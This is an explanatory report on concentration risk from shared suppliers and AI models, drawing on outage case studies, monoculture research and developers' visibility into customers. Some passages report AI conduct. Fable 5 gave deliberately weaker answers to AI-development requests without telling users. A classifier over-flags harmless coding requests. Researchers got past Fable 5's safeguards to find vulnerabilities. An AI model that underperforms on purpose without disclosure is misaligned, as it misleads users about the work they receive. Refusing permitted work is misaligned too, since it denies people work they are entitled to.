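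In their example, screening bags costs an airline 185 and an explosion costs it 1,000. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20 per cent chance of an explosion from its own bags. Bags transferred from an airline that doesn't screen carry a 10 per cent chance of an explosion. If both airlines screen, each pays 185. If only one screens, it expects to lose 285 (185 for screening and 100 from transferred bags), while the other expects to lose 200. If neither screens, each expects to lose 280. Each airline will therefore screen if the other does, but not if the other doesn't. This makes it stable for both to screen or for neither to, although both are better off when both screen.

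A fine of slightly more than 5 for not screening would be enough to move the airlines from the worse arrangement to the better one. Screening would become worthwhile even for an airline whose partner doesn't screen, and the partner would then follow. For larger numbers of organisations, *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows how to identify the smallest group that must change before the rest follow. It also shows that changing that group's choices is the cheapest way to get every organisation to change.

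Computer networks are harder to protect because one compromised machine can infect all the others. If p is the chance of a direct infection, q is the chance that an infected machine infects another and n is the number of machines, an owner whose neighbours are all unprotected will pay for protection only if it costs less than

pL(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

With the airlines' numbers, the limit is 180 for one unprotected neighbour, about 70 for ten and about 1 for fifty. Banks whose agents accept instructions from other banks' agents could face the same problem, because careful checks at one bank would not stop trouble arriving through the others.

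Encouraging banks to choose different models is harder than encouraging airlines to screen luggage. An airline has a reason to screen if the other does, but once one bank moves to B, the other should stay on A. Each bank could therefore reasonably wait for the other to accept the worse model. Kunreuther and Heal describe a similar incentive in vaccination, where each person has less reason to get vaccinated as more people do.

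In financial markets, wider adoption may instead make a shared system more attractive. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) models three reasons. Many traders acting on a prediction can make it come true, managers who depart from the consensus risk dismissal, and similar trades move prices less when there are more AI traders. In the model, everyone adopts the same system, although they would be better off with less adoption. Once adoption passes a certain level, markets are calmer on average than with diverse systems, but more volatile in a crisis. If real markets behave this way, a long quiet period would be poor evidence that a shared system is safe.

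### The case for sharing

Monoculture can benefit the people an algorithm judges. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) extended the hiring problem to many firms and applicants, where the number of jobs is fixed and applicants prefer different firms. They compared a market where all firms share one noisy estimate of each applicant with one where each firm makes its own. With a shared estimate, an applicant good enough for one firm is good enough for all, so in the theoretical model everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. The number of people without jobs stays the same. Under a shared estimate, applying to more firms doesn't improve an applicant's chances, which protects those who can't afford many applications. US college application fees, for example, were as high as $100.

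Firms do worse when they share one hiring algorithm than when they evaluate applicants separately. With separate evaluations, an applicant gets a job if any firm's estimate is high enough. When there are many firms, the highest estimate reliably separates strong applicants from weak ones, provided very large errors are rare enough, so the firms collectively hire almost exactly the best people. This holds even if each estimate is much noisier than the shared algorithm's. With one shared estimate, a strong applicant who gets an unlucky score is rejected everywhere. Peng and Garg note that their results don't address racial or socioeconomic bias, which a shared algorithm could spread across a whole market.

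Firms can share a system without using less information. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) considers a market where all firms use the average of the estimates they would otherwise have made separately. The firms still make the same decisions about each applicant, but they draw on far more information than one ordinary shared estimate would provide. The paper also finds that the loss is modest if firms can rationally choose whether to adopt a common technology. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. These findings are strong objections to the claim that monoculture always makes decisions much worse. They are less relevant to outages, because a hiring model measures how well people are matched to jobs, not what happens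 when every firm's system stops.

For outages, the best argument for sharing is that a widely used model may be better built, defended and repaired, because more customers can pay for more engineers and one repair reaches everyone. If these advantages cut A's failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent while B's stayed at 2 per cent, splitting the two banks would be worthwhile only if K exceeded about 19L.

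Diversity also has costs, such as testing a second model and training staff to supervise it. If L is $1 million, an extra $10,000 a month would double the value of K at which splitting becomes worthwhile, from $1.02 million to $2.04 million.

A second model can also give attackers another way in. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a hacker who gets through one weak link can often compromise a whole network. Suppose the two banks' systems are connected, so that a break-in at either one reaches both, and treat the failure rates for A and B as the chances of a break-in. The chance that both banks are compromised is then 1 per cent if both use A, and 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3 per cent, if one uses A and the other uses B.

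### When diversity is worth its cost

For two banks whose failures don't spread to each other, splitting them between the models is better for society when

(a − j)K > (b − a)L + D

Here a and b are the models' failure rates, j is the chance that both fail in the same month, and D is the extra monthly cost of having two models. Diversity is worth more when joint failures do a lot of additional damage and the second model usually works when the first doesn't, and less when the second model is much worse or expensive to maintain.

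AI models from different developers only partly meet the requirement that they fail separately, because their errors are often correlated. On one benchmark, the average correlation between the errors of leading AI judges from different providers was 0.42. If A's and B's failures were correlated that strongly, B would be down in about 60 per cent of the months when A was down, and K would have to exceed about 2.5L even if D were zero. Outages could be less correlated than that, or more correlated if, for instance, both developers rented computers from the same cloud company.

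The difference between a and b is also uncertain, because benchmarks don't measure how often a fraud agent built on each model fails in service. K is probably close to zero for meeting notes but could be very large for payments, depending on how many banks would stop at once, so one answer can't cover every use. Whether failures spread depends on how the banks' systems are connected, so diversity could reduce the risk from outages while increasing the risk from break-ins.

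Rewarding AI systems for behaving differently from one another may not make them do so. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models played coordination games. The models stayed as similar as before when the payoffs rewarded divergence, whereas human players became more different. In the paper's own simulated freight market, AI agents strongly agreed on the first day, but how long the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions. Prices, capacities and ratings all responded to the agents' choices. Limits on a popular AI supplier's capacity might similarly push some customers to other suppliers, but this would reduce the shared risk only if the backup model failed at different times.

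Fenmoor can estimate L and D from its own accounts. To estimate K, it would need to know which models other banks use and what those banks would do if their systems stopped.

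## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 and later failures of shared suppliers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Millions of them crashed, which stopped work at airlines, hospitals and banks in dozens of countries. Each customer had bought the software separately to protect itself from attackers, but together their purchases left many organisations dependent on one supplier. The outage is unusually well recorded because CrowdStrike published a detailed account and researchers measured some of the damage from outside. It was not a failure of AI, because although the software includes machine-learning models, the fault was in another part.

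### One field too many

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe almost everything the computer does. When an ordinary program fails, Windows can close it and keep running, but a failure in the kernel can stop Windows itself.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update to the company's sensor. The first is a new version of the sensor, which contains new code. CrowdStrike tests it, runs it on its own computers and gives it to early adopters before releasing it to everyone. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second is a set of patterns of suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike treated these patterns as configuration data, not code, and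 wanted them to arrive quickly because attackers keep changing their methods. It therefore sent them to all customers at once, including those who had chosen to stay on an older version of the sensor.

The fault had been in the sensor for almost five months. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a version released in February could examine the messages that Windows programs send each other. The file defining the patterns for this task listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. Until July, every pattern had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the last field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. CrowdStrike's automated tests also used wildcards there, and the four patterns the company sent out in March and April caused no trouble.

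On 19 July CrowdStrike sent two more patterns, one of which required a particular value in field 21. The company's validation program approved it because it was also written to expect 21 values. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value, which did not exist, it read memory beyond the end of its list and crashed Windows. An AI reviewer can similarly miss an error because it shares the mistaken assumption that caused it.

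CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Computers that came online after that were safe, but the withdrawal did not repair those that had already crashed. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* reported that someone had to start each one in Windows' safe mode and delete the update file. This usually meant going to the computer. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers and worked with CrowdStrike on an automated fix, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. About 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

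### What the outage cost

Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, as Doan and Day reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices* (2024). Microsoft attributed the wide damage to CrowdStrike's popularity with companies that run critical services. CrowdStrike's market share was also a poor guide to the danger. According to Firstpost's *Fortune 500 companies lost at least $5.4 billion because of CrowdStrike outage*, the company had 15 per cent of the security-software market in 2023 but served 298 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. A 15 per cent share adds only 0.15², or about 0.02, to a market's Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration.

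Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimated that the outage disrupted about a quarter of Fortune 500 companies and cost them $5.4 billion, and that insurers would cover 10 to 20 per cent of the loss. The estimate excludes Microsoft. The average loss ranged from $6 million for an affected manufacturer to $143 million for an airline, according to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). Software companies were among the least affected because they mostly run Linux on their cloud machines, and the update crashed only Windows machines.

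These figures come from a financial model by Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages. Delta Air Lines estimated its own cost at about $500 million, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages* (2024). Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) gives Parametrix's estimate for all the Fortune 500 airlines together as $860 million, so Delta's figure alone is more than half of that total. Delta had a reason to choose a high figure, since it was seeking damages from CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Parametrix also counted only the companies' direct losses. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights worldwide, and the cost to stranded passengers is part of K, the wider damage that the affected companies do not pay for.

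*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the disruption to hospitals remotely, using the researchers' existing system for detecting ransomware attacks, which checks whether hospitals' computers respond over the internet. Every three hours, it probed the internet addresses of hospitals that use Epic, a widely used patient-record system. The researchers counted a hospital as disrupted if the number of responses differed from its usual level by at least two standard deviations. Every two and a half hours, a second check tested the connections through which the record systems exchange data with other software.

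The researchers found disruption at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals they checked, or 34 per cent. They then examined 1,098 affected services and judged that 239 directly concerned patients, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. Most services recovered within six hours, but 43 were down for more than two days.

CrowdStrike called the study "junk science", according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025). It objected that the researchers had not confirmed with hospitals that the systems ran Windows and Falcon, or that they had really been down. This is a reasonable objection for any one hospital, and a threshold of two standard deviations will sometimes flag ordinary fluctuations. The objection is less convincing as an explanation of the total, because the second check had been finding about six failures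 a day and found 128 on 19 July. That check identified 299 of the 759 hospitals, though, so the evidence for the other 460 is weaker. The study could also have missed hospitals, because its method has difficulty detecting failures in cloud-hosted systems. It did not measure harm to patients.

### Who knew how many organisations depended on Falcon

If Fenmoor Bank had used Falcon, its risk officer would probably have listed the product as protection against attacks. A careful officer might also have kept the bank two versions behind to guard against faulty updates, but that setting covered only one of the two kinds of update. Parametrix concluded that companies had focused on cyber risks that do not spread widely and had overlooked how a protective product could concentrate risk.

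A list of the bank's own computers running Falcon wouldn't have covered all of its exposure either. The outage disrupted both the network of Providence, an American health system with 52 hospitals, and the computers of its partners, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Tips for covering the aftermath of the CrowdStrike outage*.

CrowdStrike was best placed to know how many devices ran its software, since it had a list of its customers and could count the sensors that connected to it. Microsoft published the number of affected devices a day after the crash. But a count of devices doesn't show which ones are urgently needed, such as those that run a hospital's laboratory. Tully and colleagues knew of no government body, company or trade association that could monitor the availability of health-care technology across the United States in near real time. They published their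 own measurements exactly a year after the outage.

Nobody could both stop the update and repair the computers. CrowdStrike could withdraw the update for everyone but had to leave most of the repairs to its customers, who had no setting that would have kept the update out.

### Releasing updates in stages

CrowdStrike corrected the number of fields and made the sensor check the length of its list before reading from it. It also let customers decide when and where to accept new patterns, and began releasing them in stages, sending each pattern to a small group of computers and watching for crashes before sending it to a larger group. If the first stage had contained 1 per cent of the computers that crashed, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 would have needed repair instead of 8.5 million. But staged releases also delay new protection for the remaining computers.

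Preventing the sensor's mistakes from ever crashing Windows would require changes to Windows. If a security program runs outside the kernel, its failure may leave the computer unprotected but still working. Newer versions of Windows had already moved some security functions outside the kernel, and CrowdStrike said it adopted these as they became available. But in August 2024 it thought "significant work" remained before a robust security product could do without a kernel driver.

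Sixteen months after the CrowdStrike outage, Cloudflare, which delivers and filters traffic for many websites, had a similar failure. It uses a machine-learning model to judge whether a visitor is a person or a bot, and a file lists the traffic features the model considers. On 18 November 2025, a change to a database filled this file with duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally listed about 60 features. The new version exceeded the limit of 200, which caused the software that handled customers' traffic to fail. Visitors to many websites saw error pages. An AI service that relied on Cloudflare could have become unreachable even if its model was working normally.

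Like CrowdStrike, Cloudflare released software in stages but sent configuration changes everywhere at once, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). On 5 December another configuration change disrupted 28 per cent of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare reported in a later update that it had built a tool that releases configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. CrowdStrike's account of its mistake had been public for more than a year before the November failure, but nobody was responsible for checking whether other widely used suppliers had the same gap.

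### Backups with a shared part

Cloud companies divide their computers into regions, and a customer can reduce its risk by using more than one. The Amazon Web Services outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 showed how this precaution can fail. The fault was in the Northern Virginia region, where a database service called DynamoDB became unreachable. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the fault to the program that keeps the service's internet address up to date. AWS ran three copies of this program for reliability. One copy was running late and installed an old set of addresses, and another then deleted that set as out of date, which left the service with no address.

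For about an hour and a half, users of the data-analysis service Redshift also could not run queries in any region with a common type of AWS login, because Redshift looked up those users in Northern Virginia. A customer could have deliberately avoided that region and still depended on it. Affected services included Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025). The monitoring company Ookla received reports of problems at 3,500 organisations, according to *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*.

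Cloudflare's customers had a similar problem when they tried to respond to the November outage. Most had to log in to Cloudflare's website to change their settings, but the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's own test for bots, which was also down.

Using models from several developers can also introduce a shared component, the software that sends each request to the right model. Many programmers use LiteLLM, a software library that gives access to hundreds of language models, according to NHS Digital (2026). On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirmed the compromise. The malicious code could steal passwords and access keys and install itself so that it kept running. A company that used LiteLLM to spread its work across four developers could therefore have had its keys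 to all four stolen at once.

LiteLLM believed the attack had come through Trivy, a tool in its own security checks, according to METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026). Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged version were unaffected because it specified exact versions of its components. This protected them because it covered the component the attacker had changed, whereas Falcon's version setting had not covered the update that caused the CrowdStrike outage.

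Sources differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer say in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. NHS Digital's alert indicates that they were available for almost three hours. The longer period would have given more companies' automated systems time to install them.

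### When nothing crashes

A crash is easy to notice. On 18 November, an automated test at Cloudflare detected the problem three minutes after customers' websites began to show errors. The same faulty file also caused a failure that was harder to notice. Some customers were still using an older version of Cloudflare's software, which kept running without errors but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites set to block bots using these scores turned away many real people, while customers who did not use the scores noticed nothing.

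AWS's support centre moved to a different region as planned. AWS had also designed the centre to keep working if the system that supplies account information failed to respond. Instead, that system responded with wrong information, so the centre blocked legitimate customers from opening cases for almost three hours.

A change in a model's judgement would be more like these two failures than the CrowdStrike crash. Suppose Fenmoor's fraud agent mishandles 5 per cent of its 900 daily alerts, and an update to the underlying model raises this to 8 per cent. The agent would make 27 more mistakes a day, while every screen at the bank looked normal. Analysts would need to recheck about 380 randomly chosen decisions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. At 20 decisions a day, that would take 19 days, during which the agent would make about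 500 additional mistakes.

If ten banks had the same problem and combined their checks, they would reach 380 checked decisions in two days. But they would need to know that their agents used the same model, and agree on what counts as a mistake. The analysts would also have to recognise the mistakes, which is harder if they rely on another AI system that tends to make the same ones.

### Repairing a hosted model

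A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can replace a faulty version without visiting any customer. Cloudflare's recovery in November 2025 was similar. Engineers restored an earlier copy of the file and restarted the affected software. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the trouble began, and all services had recovered within another three hours. CrowdStrike's customers had a harder recovery because their computers could not be restored this way.

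Central repair can still be slow. AWS restored DynamoDB's address in about two and a half hours, but by then the system that manages its servers had so much work to catch up on that tasks expired before it could finish them, and the engineers had no established procedure for restarting it. Most services took more than 14 hours from the start of the outage to recover, and the last Redshift databases took about 28. A restored AI model could be overloaded in the same way if thousands of organisations sent it their delayed work at once.

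More of the repair also falls to individual customers when an AI system has acted on its mistakes. If Fenmoor's agent has let fraudulent payments through, restoring the earlier model will not bring the money back. Fenmoor and every other bank that used the model must find and correct their own bad decisions. After the LiteLLM compromise, PyPI and LiteLLM removed the malicious packages within hours, but stolen keys remained usable until their owners replaced them. Users also had to search their systems to find out whether they had installed the bad versions, whereas CrowdStrike's customers knew which computers had crashed.

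The failure of another supplier may also hurt different organisations most. Parametrix warned insurers against using the CrowdStrike outage as their main model for failures at cloud companies. Health-care providers had the largest estimated losses in July 2024, but Parametrix found them less exposed to outages at the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The losses from an AI model's failure would depend on which organisations used it and how much of their work they had given it, and the developer has some of this information.

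## What model developers can see and control after a sale

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the public. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic didn't know which users were foreign, so it couldn't block only them. Instead, it switched the model off for every customer in the world within an evening.

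### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The order was an export control, a legal limit on supplying a product to foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An account may record a company's billing address, but that doesn't show the nationality of each employee who uses it. Customers could face the same difficulty. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a law firm's note, warned that they might need controls wherever they had built a restricted model into internal tools or agents, since a foreign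 employee could reach the model through them.

The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or remove the model, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026).

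Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, timed the cut-off with a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The model replied just before 9:58 pm Eastern time. At 9:59 the script received an error message with advice to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. A person can follow that advice, but a program that calls the model will fail unless its programmers have written code to switch models. In Anthropic's own applications, new sessions moved to Opus 4.8 or the user's default model, according to Claude Marketplaces, a community digest. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from its Copilot coding assistant and kept the other Claude models.

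ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a development project that stopped because the older models were much less accurate at the task. British MP Al Carns said UK hospitals and companies had already been using Fable 5, but IBTimes UK does not report what they used it for.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July and promised to restore it on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible. Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and passes any it blocks to Opus 4.8. The company acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless coding requests more often than before. A customer that had tested Fable 5 in June therefore got a slightly different product in July.

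The suspension is weak evidence about deep dependence, because the model was only three days old. Few organisations could have finished a security review in that time, and fewer still could have moved staff to other work, as Fenmoor did after installing its fraud agent. Almost every customer had worked without Fable 5 on 8 June and could go back to whatever it had used then. Anthropic described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure covers everyone who could use it, including people whose work didn't rely on it. Withdrawing a model after two years in service would be a much harder test.

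### What reaches the developer's computers

Each request to a hosted model includes a key that identifies an account. The developer can count the account's requests, measure how much text it sends and see which version of the model it calls. If the developer stores the prompts and replies, it can also see what people ask the model to do.

The developer can't see what happens to the model's reply. A reply of "probably fraudulent" might block a payment or go to an analyst who ignores it. The requests also don't show whether the customer has a backup, or who the final user is when the account belongs to another company. Four of Fenmoor's products run on the same model, and the developer would see them roughly like this.

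| Product | Account the developer sees | What stored prompts could reveal | What the developer can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer chat | The chat vendor's | Customers' questions, perhaps the bank's name | Whether staff could answer the questions instead |
| Loan-file summaries | The cloud company's, or one of its customers' | Nothing, if they stay with the cloud company | Whether anyone still reads the full file |
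| Office software | The software vendor's | Drafts and emails, if the vendor's contract lets the developer keep them | Which documents matter |
| Fraud-alert agent | The cloud company's, or the agent platform's | Nothing, if they stay with the cloud company | That nine of twelve analysts have moved |

Fenmoor has no account of its own in any of these rows, so a developer that wanted to warn the bank about a fault would first have to find out that it existed.

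A customer's spending is a poor substitute for the missing information. Suppose the fraud agent sends the model 4,000 tokens (fragments of words) for each of its 900 daily alerts and gets 300 back. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI's price for GPT-6.2 Sol as $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million returned. At those prices, the bank pays $7.20 a day for tokens sent and $2.70 for tokens returned, or $9.90 in total. A developer that ranked its customers by revenue would put the bank near the bottom.

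### Resellers, deleted prompts and downloaded models

A cloud company that resells a model holds the contract with the customer and runs the model on its own service. Amazon has long told customers of Bedrock, its service for hosted models, that it doesn't share their prompts with the models' developers. The developer may still learn how much the service is used, but it has to rely on the reseller for any information about the customers.

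Some customers also buy zero data retention, which means the developer doesn't keep prompts and replies once it has answered. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this, but it leaves the developer with little to examine if something goes wrong. For Fable 5, Anthropic made an exception and kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. It acknowledged that this had real drawbacks with customers, and by September it had relaxed the requirement somewhat. GitHub (2026) announced that eligible enterprises could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, without retention until the end of the year. After that they will have to accept automated safety monitoring, although they may keep the data in their own storage under their own encryption keys. The monitoring is meant to catch misuse, so even if it works perfectly, Anthropic may not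 learn from it that a bank has no backup.

When a company uses a model through a software vendor, the model's developer and the user may not know about each other. When Fable 5 returned errors in Copilot for several hours in July, GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) attributed the errors to "an upstream model provider" and said users could choose another model.

Developers see the least about how their models are used when the models are open-weight, because users run the files on their own computers and send the developer no requests. The developer can count downloads, but the count doesn't show whether a copy is on a student's laptop or in a hospital's records system. Users are protected from a sudden withdrawal because nobody else can switch off their copies, but this also means that nobody can repair a hidden flaw in every copy at once. Each user has to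 hear about the flaw and replace the files.

### Summarising use without reading conversations

Developers that do store conversations still have to protect people's privacy. To do this, Anthropic uses Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024). A language model records features of each conversation, such as its topic, but leaves out personal details. Software then groups conversations with similar features, and a model writes a title and a short description for each group. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts then browse the groups, which Clio arranges from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

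The researchers tested Clio on conversations they had generated about known topics, and it recovered the distribution of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that produced spam for search engines, even though no single conversation looked especially suspicious. Combining records can therefore reveal a pattern that no single record shows, and an assessment of shared dependence would need to do the same.

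The privacy rules hinder that second use, though. If a vendor serves 100 banks through one account, a method that counts accounts will treat all their fraud alerts as one customer's and may discard the group as too small. Clio also describes what people ask for, so requests from two banks to summarise loan files would look alike even if one bank treated the summaries as a convenience and the other no longer read the files.

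Anthropic uses the same approach for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The September 2025 edition, by Appel, McCrory and colleagues, was the first to cover businesses that connect to the model through its API. In a sample of about a million API exchanges, 77 per cent showed automation, in which the user hands over a whole task, compared with about half on Claude's consumer application. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 44 per cent of the API sample. Businesses therefore seem to have been passing work to the model already with little back-and-forth, though a program that hands over a task may still send the result to a person for approval. The sample also left out customers who reach Claude through a cloud company, who may include many of the larger and more regulated ones.

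OpenAI has published less about what its business customers do. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers, so that no researcher read the messages, and found that more than 70 per cent of messages on consumer plans were unrelated to work. It excluded business plans and the API, which OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) covers. That report found that weekly messages on ChatGPT Enterprise grew about eightfold in a year and that workers said they saved 40 to 60 minutes a day. A company would choose figures like these to show prospective customers. They don't measure how many customers could keep operating if the service stopped, which OpenAI may well not know.

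### Degraded answers in August 2025

A developer can also miss faults in its own service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to the routing on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. The third, in software that prepares the model for a particular kind of chip, sometimes excluded the most likely next word from consideration.

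Users began complaining in early August, but their reports were hard to tell apart from the usual complaints. Anthropic opened an investigation only towards the end of the month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so they seemed unrelated. Privacy rules, which Anthropic defended, kept engineers from examining the most useful evidence, users' conversations, unless a user had submitted them as feedback.

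The damage was also uneven, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted, while the others may have noticed nothing.

At the starting rate of 0.8 per cent, about seven of a fraud agent's 900 daily alerts would go to the wrong servers. Analysts who checked 20 random decisions a day would see one of these about every six days, and most of those decisions might still be right, so Fenmoor would have almost no chance of noticing. Anthropic had every customer's traffic and still needed several weeks, so the combined data was not enough without a test sensitive to the fault. It promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

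### Policies, vetting and retirement dates

Developers have several ways to influence how customers use a model. The mildest is a usage policy, which customers accept when they sign up. In areas such as finance, health care and law, Anthropic's policy requires a qualified person to review the model's output before consumers receive it. In 2025 the company clarified that this requirement does not apply to dealings between businesses. Anthropic can't observe the reviews, so it relies largely on customers' assurances that they happen.

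Rules about what goes into the model are easier to enforce, because the developer can screen requests automatically. This screening may change a product without the customer knowing. AI Central reported in *Grounded* that Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weaker answers to requests it classified as work on building advanced language models. A paragraph on page 13 of a 319-page document disclosed this, but users saw no notice. After developers objected, Anthropic apologised and kept the restriction, but began telling users whenever Opus 4.8 was answering instead of Fable 5.

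Developers vet customers before the sale. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. OpenAI says it typically relies on custom contracts with large partners. Both kinds of vetting concern what a customer might do with the model, so a well-behaved customer that had come to rely on it completely would easily pass.

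Retiring a model affects far more customers than any ban, and it happens on a schedule. On 11 June 2026 OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would remove GPT-5, o3 and several related models from its API on 11 December. TecAdmin points out that programs that still call them will get an error, and customers' fine-tuned versions will stop working on the same day. OpenAI's suggested replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for each token sent. Six months is long enough for an organisation that knows it uses the model, but Fenmoor would depend on its vendors to notice.

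From 1 December 2026, Google automatically sends requests for two retired Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The customer's program keeps running, but its answers, speed and cost may change. This avoids an outage, but a bank that missed the announcement could spend weeks using a different model to assess its fraud alerts.

Resellers and vendors also set their own dates for retiring models. Amazon and Google set separate schedules for the Claude models on their clouds. On 31 July GitHub (2026) announced that it would drop Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 from Copilot on 1 September, along with Sonnet 4.6 for most customers. Anthropic planned to keep all four available until at least late November. A Copilot customer who followed only Anthropic's schedule would have prepared for the change almost three months too late.

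### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers choose among models from several developers. SpaceX, which also owns the AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying the editor on 12 November. Its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken contracts with it. It gave the longest notice the contract provided, 76 days, and withheld future models in the meantime.

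OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic, according to Michael Truell, a co-founder, quoted in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Truell had an obvious interest in giving a low figure, and an average doesn't show the effect on programmers who used OpenAI's models for everything. He added that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". Many integrators treat a model supplier this way until the supplier has a reason to object to them.

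Programmers could have kept some access by buying it directly from OpenAI and entering their own key in the editor. They could then have typed questions into the editor much as before, at extra cost. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists what this would not have covered, including autocomplete, background agents and automations. Work that ran unattended would therefore have needed another model.

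OpenAI did not go through with the cut-off. It extended the deadline when it arrived, and the companies announced a new agreement on 2 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's existing models and gained the newer ones. The agreement also strengthens the protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms (The Standard, 2026, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*).

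Fable 5's customers had a few hours' notice and no choice, while Cursor's had eleven weeks and several alternatives. A long notice period lets customers leave one at a time, so they don't all need a replacement at once. But OpenAI owed its notice to Cursor, not to the programmers who would have lost access. They had no contract with OpenAI for those models and learned of the decision from a blog post. OpenAI acknowledged that its decision affected these programmers most.

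### Duties under European law

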